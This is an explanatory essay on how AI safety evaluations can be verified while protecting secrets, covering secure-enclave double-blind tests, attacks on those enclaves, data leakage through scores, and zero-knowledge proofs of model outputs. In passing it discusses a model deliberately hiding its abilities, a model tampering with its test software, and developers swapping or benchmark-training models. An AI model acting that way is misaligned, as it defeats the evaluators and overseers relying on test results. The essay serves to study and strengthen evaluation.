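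The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and they think OpenAI's November terms retreat from Altman's promise and make it easier to hide things.

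Both accounts could be partly right, because an employee can break the rules for sending information even when the evaluator is entitled to receive it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge. Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now tell evaluators less than the rules allow, because they could be fired for a mistake.

US law grants immunity for reports to officials, but this offers little help to employees who share information with METR, a private nonprofit. A developer can reduce their legal risk by stating in writing, before an evaluation begins, which employees may share what, through which channel, and who decides unclear cases. Anthropic at least makes openness the default by encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

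### Government tests with unpublished results

Government testers can sometimes see more than a nonprofit, but the public may learn less from them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the agent itself to take control in about half of its attempts. OpenAI described this publicly in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), but a company has less reason to publicise a test that found flaws it couldn't fix.

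In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House wouldn't release its updated framework for voluntary testing of advanced models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't know which companies take part, who the evaluators are, what criteria they apply or how the models did. It accepts the main argument for secrecy, that some details of an evaluation could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and proposes withholding those details and publishing the rest.

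Most of what the White House is hiding seems safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from the definition of a covered model. Without that definition, a company whose model fails can't show that officials treated it unfairly, and the public can't tell whether a company passed because of its test results or its connections. A government could publish its criteria, the names of its testers and a list of the models tested, and still keep the questions and the dangerous answers secret. Britain's AI Security Institute has published findings from its cyber tests, so confidential access doesn't rule out publishing some results.

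### A secret result with a government's word behind it

A stronger case for withholding a method arose on 5 December 2026, when *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

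The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is better support than a redaction statement about a model's overall risk, because a cryptographer can check a mathematical attack step by step, while METR had to weigh surveys and imperfect tests. But the briefing could have contained anything from a full proof to a summary, so the public doesn't know how much of the mathematics British experts checked themselves.

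Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Two competing companies reported weaknesses, and both moved their switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do over a false alarm. Three days before their statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

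The companies told organisations which standards remain sound, the information most of them need to act, and withheld what an attacker would need. They left out much that people wanted to know. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a standard that banks use online. Nobody outside the small group with the details can assess the claim that there is no immediate threat, and an organisation with hundreds of old systems can't tell which to replace first.

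The agencies that vouch for such a claim aren't entirely disinterested either. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and Britain's cybersecurity agency belongs to GCHQ, which does both for the UK, so an unpublished weakness can be useful to them. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

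## Testing a secret model with secret questions in a secure enclave

When an evaluator with private questions tests a model with private weights, whoever controls the computer can usually read what the other side has supplied. A secure enclave could prevent this. It is a protected part of a chip that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The two sides agree on a program, send their secrets to an enclave that runs only that program, and get back a score. In principle this protects both sides' secrets in many tests, but each side has to know what the enclave is running before it sends anything.

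### From a key in the chip to a signed report

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which people can use to check the signature. If the secret numbers leak, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

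Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A technician who copied the memory or the disk should get only scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer, so both sides need to know exactly which software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the operating system and the application. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the full set of hashes, and this signed statement is called an attestation.

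The person checking the attestation supplies a random number that must appear in it, so an old attestation can't be reused. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Only that enclave can read data encrypted with that key, so nobody can pass the check with one machine and collect the secrets on another.

A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which the same public source code always produces the same file. Anyone can then read the code, rebuild it and compare hashes, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Intel and AMD keep the code for the lowest layers secret, so users have to trust the chipmaker for those layers, though they can refuse a chip whose firmware is older than a version they choose.

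Each side sends its data only when every hash matches. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the check has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia systems that encrypt traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation passes.

The check doesn't cover anything the machine loads after the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 issues in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them severe. The system read some configuration files after measuring its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it load hostile code without changing the hash.

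The same problem casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' speculation that if an advanced model tampered with its test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. A measurement taken at launch wouldn't reflect a later change unless something measured the software again.

### Gemini and questions no model had seen

Google DeepMind published its first double-blind evaluations on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. In the first test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second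 test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave combined an Intel processor with one Nvidia H100 GPU on Google's cloud. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange between the two sides. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
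2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with secret passages of the code redacted.
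6. Each side reads the other's redacted code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

The code that runs a model reveals its architecture, so a developer will want to redact some of it in the fifth step. But an evaluator can't safely approve code it hasn't read, because a redacted passage might copy the questions and send them out of the enclave.

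Trask and colleagues address this problem with an allow-list. Even the most secret model consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that come from public software libraries. The design lies in how the developer combines them. A checking tool confirms that the hidden passages of code use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't transmit the test questions, without learning how the model works. An evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

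The paper is inconsistent about what left the enclave. Its overview diagram shows only aggregate results going to the evaluator, but the paper also describes AVERI staff decrypting and grading the model's outputs in the AILuminate test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google couldn't see the prompts or responses in either test, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

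That arrangement is sensible for catching cheating or a faulty automatic grader, but Google had to trust AVERI's grading. Trask and colleagues publish neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so readers can't use the pilot to judge how safe Gemini is. The pilot is evidence only that two organisations can carry out such a test.

### What AVERI still had to trust Google for

The pilot didn't fully follow its design. Rewriting Gemini to use only operations from public libraries would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code or check all of it against the allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

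Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outside parties have validated the build process, but this gives weaker assurance than letting anyone rebuild the software and compare. Finally, the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

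These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to break the protection, which is reassuring if neither wants the secret. Trask and colleagues write of "cryptographic guarantees", but AVERI's protection against deliberate cheating depended partly on Google's honesty. Google's weights were better protected from AVERI, since they never left Google's cloud in readable form.

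Google had little reason to cheat in a demonstration of its own trustworthiness. The setup also makes it much harder for test questions to end up in training data by accident, which may be more common than cheating. An evaluator that wants protection from a dishonest developer should ask for a different company's cloud, or at least a different verifier. Using a different verifier seems feasible even on Google's cloud. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed a version of the same service in which Intel handled attestation and found no major vulnerabilities.

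### Attacks on the chips

Even a perfectly run test depends on the chip's security, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these chips. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment available second-hand to build, for under $1,000, a device that sits between a processor and its memory and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but current server chips encrypt the same data in the same memory location identically every time. The researchers used such patterns to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that had passed every check. They could then sign false reports for software running without protection, and could present an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own.

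Intel has indicated that it can't fix this vulnerability on existing processors with an update. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD also said their products aren't meant to stop attacks requiring physical access. That limit is reasonable for customers who trust the data centre, but it is a problem for an evaluator who chose an enclave to avoid trusting the machine's owner.

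A foreign intelligence service could easily afford the equipment for a physical attack, so a developer worried about theft has to consider who can get near the machine. Users can choose to accept attestations only from chips in verified locations, or only from a list of chips known to be in secure buildings. A physical attack threatens the weights if the evaluator houses the enclave, and the questions if the developer does. A cloud company that wants neither is the safer host, provided its buildings are well guarded.

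Other attacks need no physical access. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious cloud operator can work out what someone typed to a model inside an Intel enclave. Before a model processes a prompt, a program splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks each one up in a table. The operator can't read the encrypted memory but can detect which parts of it the program uses and reconstruct the prompt from that. Protecting the GPU doesn't prevent this, because the lookup happens on the main processor.

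This attack recovers what an evaluator wants to hide, and the Gemini pilot used the same Intel technology. In its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel accepts that such inference may be possible but says software inside the enclave can prevent it if programmers follow Intel's guidance. AMD, in its own *TDXRay* (2026), classes the techniques as known behaviour that its enclaves aren't meant to stop. Both companies therefore leave prevention to whoever writes the software. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a lookup program whose memory use doesn't depend on the text, and found the slowdown acceptable. Before uploading any questions, an evaluator should ask whether the developer uses something similar.

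Some flaws are easier to fix. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a malicious cloud host could use software alone to read the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers told AMD in August 2025 and that AMD published security guidance and firmware patches in April 2026. Evaluators can now refuse to use an unpatched machine, but anyone who relied on one of these enclaves between those dates could not have known about the flaw. Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted chip would avoid this kind of risk, but they are far slower.

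### Two earlier trials, and the cost

| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits, 2025 | Gemini pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Llama 3.1 8B, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Hardware | H100 GPU and AMD processor | Ordinary processors, no GPU | H100 GPU and Intel processor |
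| Cloud | Microsoft | Amazon | Google, also the developer |

OpenMined ran the 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models and the five rows for the institute's secret data. Neither side put real secrets at risk, and the researcher could see the whole model architecture, so the pilot did not address the hardest part of the problem. It was stricter than the Gemini pilot in one respect, because neither side owned the cloud. Microsoft and Nvidia provided the attestation services.

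The pilot's most useful measurement was how long people took. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computer needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. Two years later, *Double Blind Evals* still names legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles. A developer and an evaluator who expect to work together repeatedly could save much of that time by agreeing on standard code once, then changing only the model and the questions.

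*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for customers to confirm, without seeing the weights, that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. The Gemini pilot's seven steps don't include this check. A double-blind test on its own shows only which model ran in the enclave that day, and the developer could be selling a different one. In the paper's design, the enclave publishes the result in a public log, along with signed hashes of the model, the questions and the grading code. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log.

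The prototype was very slow because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times comes from comparing the GPU with an ordinary processor that wasn't running an enclave.

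The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so an audit of the compressed version is weaker evidence about the model on sale.

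The overhead in enclaves with GPUs turned out to be much lower than Schnabl and colleagues expected. They had thought it might fall to about five times. *Double Blind Evals* puts it at under 5%, but that figure comes from an Nvidia blog post, not the pilot. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured it on the type of machine the Gemini pilot used. Without the enclave's protections, the machine produced 17.7% more tokens a second with one model and 21.1% more with a larger one. A test that would take ten hours on an unprotected machine would therefore take about twelve in an enclave, which few evaluators would mind. Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, one of the machine's security features, so a fully secured machine might perform differently.

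The largest models are harder to test this way because they need many GPUs at once. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems can encrypt the links between GPUs in a single machine. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many machines as their next milestone. The timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could reveal something about the model's design, according to the 2024 pilot's write-up.

### How much a score can give away

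An enclave protects its contents, but the test result has to leave the enclave and can carry secrets out. An allow-list stops hidden code from opening a network connection, but it doesn't by itself stop a dishonest grader from hiding information in the score.

Suppose the enclave releases only the number of questions that the model passed, out of 1,000. That number can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so it can carry at most

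log₂(1,001) ≈ 9.97 bits

or about 10 bits of information. An 8-gigabyte model file contains 64 billion bits. Even if a malicious grader could read the weights and used every score to pass on a new piece of them, copying the file would take

64,000,000,000 / 9.97 ≈ 6.4 billion runs

At one run a minute, that is about 12,000 years. The enclave can release more detailed results, but the number of runs falls quickly:

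| What leaves the enclave after each run | Most it can carry | Runs to copy 8 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail for the whole test | 1 bit | 64 billion |
| The number of questions passed | 10 bits | 6.4 billion |
| A pass or fail for each question | 1,000 bits | 64 million |
| Full answers of 500 tokens each | 8.5 million bits | 7,500 |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama 3.2's, so each token can carry up to 17 bits. These are upper limits that only code written to smuggle out the weights could approach. Honest answers reveal far less about the weights, although a rival could still use them for distillation.

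The calculation is reassuring about weights but much less so about know-how. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, more than enough to encode the number of layers in a network. A dishonest grader could count the layers, find 61, and report that the model had passed 61 questions. It could report another design choice in a second run, and after ten runs it could have leaked 100 bits. A developer would notice only if an odd score made them suspicious.

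The best protection is to give the grader only the text of the model's answers, so that it can't access the model and count its layers. The developer can check this restriction in the sixth step without reading the questions. The developer should also limit the number of runs and approve each one.

That protection isn't available for white-box tests, because the evaluator's code needs the model's activations. The developer would have to read that code closely enough to be sure the result reveals nothing about the model's design, so the evaluator would lose some of the secrecy of its methods. The same limit on the score also protects the evaluator, since a developer that receives only the pass count learns at most ten bits about the questions, whatever its own code does.

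An enclave test can reveal facts about a model's design even if everyone involved is honest. Tinfoil (2026), a company that promotes enclaves for this purpose, warns that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. The published description of the Gemini pilot names a machine with a single GPU and 80 gigabytes of GPU memory. Unless part of the model stayed in the main processor's memory, a reader can infer that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite takes up less than 80 gigabytes, or fewer than 40 billion weights if each needs two bytes. Google evidently didn't mind, but a developer that wanted to keep its model's size secret would have to run the test on a larger machine than it needed or withhold the hardware details.

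## Proving a test result without revealing the model

A test run in a secure enclave is only as secure as the enclave's chip. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, needs no trusted chip. The developer runs the test on its own machines and publishes the score with a proof. Anyone can then check that a particular model produced that score, and the weights never leave the company. Making the proof takes many times more computing than running the test, so enclaves are still much cheaper.

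### From weights to a statement

The developer first has to lock in which model the test result applies to. It publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights and a random number. Nobody can recover the weights from the code, and the developer can't find different weights that produce the same code. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess, for instance that a "new" model is a copy of a public one.

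The proof also relies on the developer being able to open the commitment later at chosen positions and show that the values there match the code, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes. Unless the system masks those values, each proof reveals a little about the weights. The *Sable* system (2026) does not mask them and would leak a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, so it is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

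The evaluator should choose the questions after the developer has committed to its weights. Otherwise the developer could train a model on the questions and commit to that one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into its protocol. The evaluator sets the scoring rule, the developer commits to its weights, and the evaluator then sends the questions. The proof hides the weights from the evaluator, but the developer still sees the questions because it has to run the model on them, and it could train its next model on them. An evaluator with a few irreplaceable questions about pathogens would still want an enclave to hide them from the developer.

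Next, the developer turns the test into a fixed calculation. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer rounds the model's weights to integers. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation, becomes a set of very long sums. For other functions, the developer uses a public table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

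The proof must also cover the scoring rule. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but if the model has to write a program, the proof must include running that program. If another language model grades the answers, the grader needs its own proof. A model that searches the web during the test isn't performing a fixed calculation.

A method called sumcheck lets the checker verify the developer's sums without redoing them. The checker sends a random number, the developer replies, and each exchange halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 exchanges. The checker would almost certainly catch a developer that had altered one term, because the developer couldn't predict the random numbers. In practice a hash function usually supplies these numbers, so the developer can produce the whole proof alone.

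In simplified symbols, the developer proves that it knows W and r such that

c = Com(W, r) and s = (1/N) × Σ g(f(xᵢ, W), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the questions, from i = 1 to N.

- W is the model's weights and r is the random number. Both stay secret.
- c is the published commitment, and Com is the function that produces it.
- xᵢ is question number i, and yᵢ is its correct answer.
- f is the model's architecture, so f(xᵢ, W) is the answer that the model gives with these weights.
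- g is the scoring rule, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- s is the score, the share of the N questions that the model got right.

The checker needs f and everything else here except W and r. This is a serious limit for a developer worried about losing know-how, because the proof protects the weights but usually reveals the architecture, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic withhold.

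Some systems also need public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. To prevent this, many people usually generate the parameters together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their share of the secret numbers.

### The first demonstration

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of proofs for test results. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that people can check without contacting whoever made it.) Their software, ezkl, converts models from a standard file format into provable calculations. They tried it on eight small models, including these six:

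| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one run | Time to check | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |
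| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |

The developer's machine has to hold a file called the proving key in memory, and the size of this file was the main limit on which models could be used. Proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, which is why nanoGPT took longer than an image generator with four times as many parameters. Each run of nanoGPT produces one token, so proving 1,000 multiple-choice answers one after another would take 32 days.

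The developer can publish the proofs for all the questions together, but this reveals every answer, and a rival could use the answers to train its own model (distillation). With more computing, the developer can instead publish a single proof that verifies all the others and reveals only the score.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Proving a large language model's calculation is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues list the main systems. In 2025, zkGPT took 21.8 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a model from 2019. An older system, zkLLM, needs about 13 minutes to prove a 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a model of the same size, but they added up separate timings of the main operations on synthetic data rather than timing a complete proof.

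Results from the second half of 2026 involve larger models. Attestable, a startup, reports proving 53 tokens a second from Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU. It hasn't published its code, and according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it hasn't named its proof system either, so outsiders can't assess its security. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) ran Llama-2-70B on a machine with two terabytes of memory and took 21 minutes to prove 5 of the 163 parts of the calculation. They don't claim that their system is zero-knowledge.

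The largest model is Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released the system that proves it, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs:

| Step | Cost |
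|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | 110 tokens a second on one H100, or about 9 seconds for a 1,024-token request |
| Memory | 80 GB on the GPU and about 290 GB on the host machine |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for each request |
| Checking | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | 72 times as much across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

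Checking a proof takes longer than making it, but the checker needs neither a GPU nor the weights. Extra threads barely speed up a single check, so someone with 1,000 proofs would do better to run 24 checks at once, and could finish in about 15 minutes. Making those proofs would take about two and a half hours on one GPU.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In April 2026, Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. That was fair then, but it is now out of date for short requests.

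Model size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to proving results from frontier models, though developers rarely publish how large their models are. Text length is a bigger problem, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the question, while a model working as an agent on a hacking test can produce 100,000. Part of the work grows with the square of the length, so a text 100 times as long would need 10,000 times as much of that work. FlashProve also requires a model that, like Maverick, uses only some of its parameters at a time. For now, a developer could prove a score on short multiple-choice questions, but not on the long agentic tests that matter most for dangerous abilities.

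Proofs about training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of light fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 100,000 steps at two minutes each would take more than four months.

### Is this the model that passed?

Like an enclave test, a proved score doesn't show that the developer sells the model that was tested. To show that, the developer can publish the commitment alongside the score and later prove that the same committed weights produce the answers customers receive. A 2026 workshop on AI verification gave this kind of check considerable attention, and *AViD Workshop 2026* calls it technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want the check, because it could reveal that an insider or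 intruder had tampered with a model in use.

South and colleagues suggest that the developer answer at once and supply the proof later, either for every answer or only when a customer challenges one. Strictly speaking, a late proof shows that the committed model can produce the answer, not that it did so at the time.

Random challenges make checking affordable. Suppose 1% of answers come from a swapped model, and that a swapped answer always fails its check. The chance that one random check misses the swap is 0.99, so the chance that 300 checks catch at least one is

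1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

or about 95%, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures in a safety test. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers the developer has served. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs of full-length requests take 47 minutes on one GPU, whereas proving a million would take 108 days.

The calculation assumes that the developer can't tell beforehand which answers someone will check. If the developer recognises an evaluator's account, it can serve the tested model to that account and a different model to other customers, so the sample should come from ordinary customers' answers. The developer should also sign each answer as it sends it, so that it can't disown the answer later. If it refuses to prove an answer, that should count as a failed check.

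Lim and Yong apply the same idea within a single answer by proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Their run of a 70-billion-parameter model had two parts that they always check and 161 others, from which they sampled three. If one of the 161 is false, an audit has only a 1.9% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. They also warn against letting the developer's software choose the sample, because a cheating developer could generate new samples until one missed the false part. On GPT-2, each new sample would take 12.5 milliseconds.

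Checks can be even faster if secrecy matters less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a sampled check that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. But its proofs include some of the model's weights, so it is a poor choice for a closed model.

The harder problem is that an honest developer could fail the check. FlashProve covers a version of the model that uses integers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services generally use decimal arithmetic and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer version, and none matched the integer version's top choice at every token. A strict spot check would have flagged all 192, although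 nobody had swapped the model.

The developer could serve the integer version to everyone, or the check could allow small differences, which would also give a dishonest developer some room to cheat. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from an unmodified service, including random choices and a hidden system prompt. The main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument is still unresolved.

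Even a perfect match covers only what the developer committed to. If the commitment covers only the weights, the developer can change the system prompt, remove a filter or add a tool without failing a check.

### Three meanings of "safety proof"

A zero-knowledge proof of a test result shows that the committed model got a certain score on certain questions, but it can't show that the questions were good. If a developer writes ten questions that openly ask for bomb-making instructions and its model refuses them all, the developer can prove the perfect score, but readers still won't know what the model does when someone disguises the request.

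South and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a developer trains a model to do well on a known benchmark, commits to that model and serves it unchanged to everyone. Every proof would be valid. If a model deliberately hid its abilities, the proof of its low score would also be valid. Preventing a developer from lying about the result is useful, but most of the problems with safety tests described earlier don't involve lying.

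Formal verification, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, tested or not. An engineer might prove that a filter's software never passes a request with a risk score above the threshold. But the proof wouldn't show that dangerous requests get high scores. Nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm" as a specification for a language model.

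FlashProve's safeguards show how limited such a proof can be even for ordinary software. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow reference version of the checking program. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The fast checker has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. The cryptography company Succinct describes a similar difficulty in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows, but a person has to confirm that it means what its author intended, which for a full protocol can require reading a thousand lines of code.

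A safety case can include a proved test score and a formally verified filter as evidence, but it also needs judgements that neither can replace, such as whether real attacks resemble the test questions. The conclusion that matters to a regulator is that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and that conclusion is never as certain as a mathematical proof. A developer that advertises "provably safe" AI should say which claim it has proved.

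### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Arms inspectors face a similar problem. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors must check that the warheads it hands over are real, but the country won't let them see how a warhead works. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to compare an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, called the template.

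The host country fires neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through. Those counts form a picture of the inside, so the inspectors must not see them. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count that will bring the total to a fixed number, say 1,000, if the object matches the template. The host loads 700 into a detector behind a part of the template that lets 300 neutrons through. A genuine warhead adds 300, and the detector reads 1,000, give or take about 32 for random variation. Every other detector also reads about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank picture. If a dummy let 450 neutrons through at that point, the detector would read about 1,150.

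The host could try to load the detectors so that a dummy passes. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object. If the host loads both sets for the dummy, the template fails. If it loads only one, there is a one-in-two chance that the inspectors will put that set behind the dummy. Over five rounds, the host's chance of going undetected falls to 1 in 32.

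The method protects the design because the inspectors know the correct reading in advance, so they learn nothing about the design from seeing it. If they asked how much plutonium the object contained, the answer itself would be a secret. However, the test can only show whether an object matches the template, so the inspectors also need confidence that the template is genuine. They could take it from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence.

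For AI, the template is the version of the model that evaluators tested, and its commitment lets others compare models with it without seeing the weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, sketches rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would give at least one independent body a commitment to every saved version of a model, without revealing the model itself, and would need approval before using a model, even internally. The commitments to approved models would then form a list of templates.

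Comparing two computer files is easier than comparing two warheads, because files either match exactly or don't. But the template, the reference that copies are checked against, is harder to trust with AI. A warhead taken from an active missile is almost certainly real, whereas a model's use in an active data centre doesn't show that it is safe. The evidence for its safety comes from tests, and if those tests missed a dangerous ability in the template, every approved copy will have it too.

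Developers also update their models far more often than countries redesign warheads. The independent body would have to retest each new version or decide which changes were too small to matter. It couldn't use a commitment to decide, because changing one weight alters the commitment as completely as changing all of them.

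## Publishing safety evidence with lawful redactions

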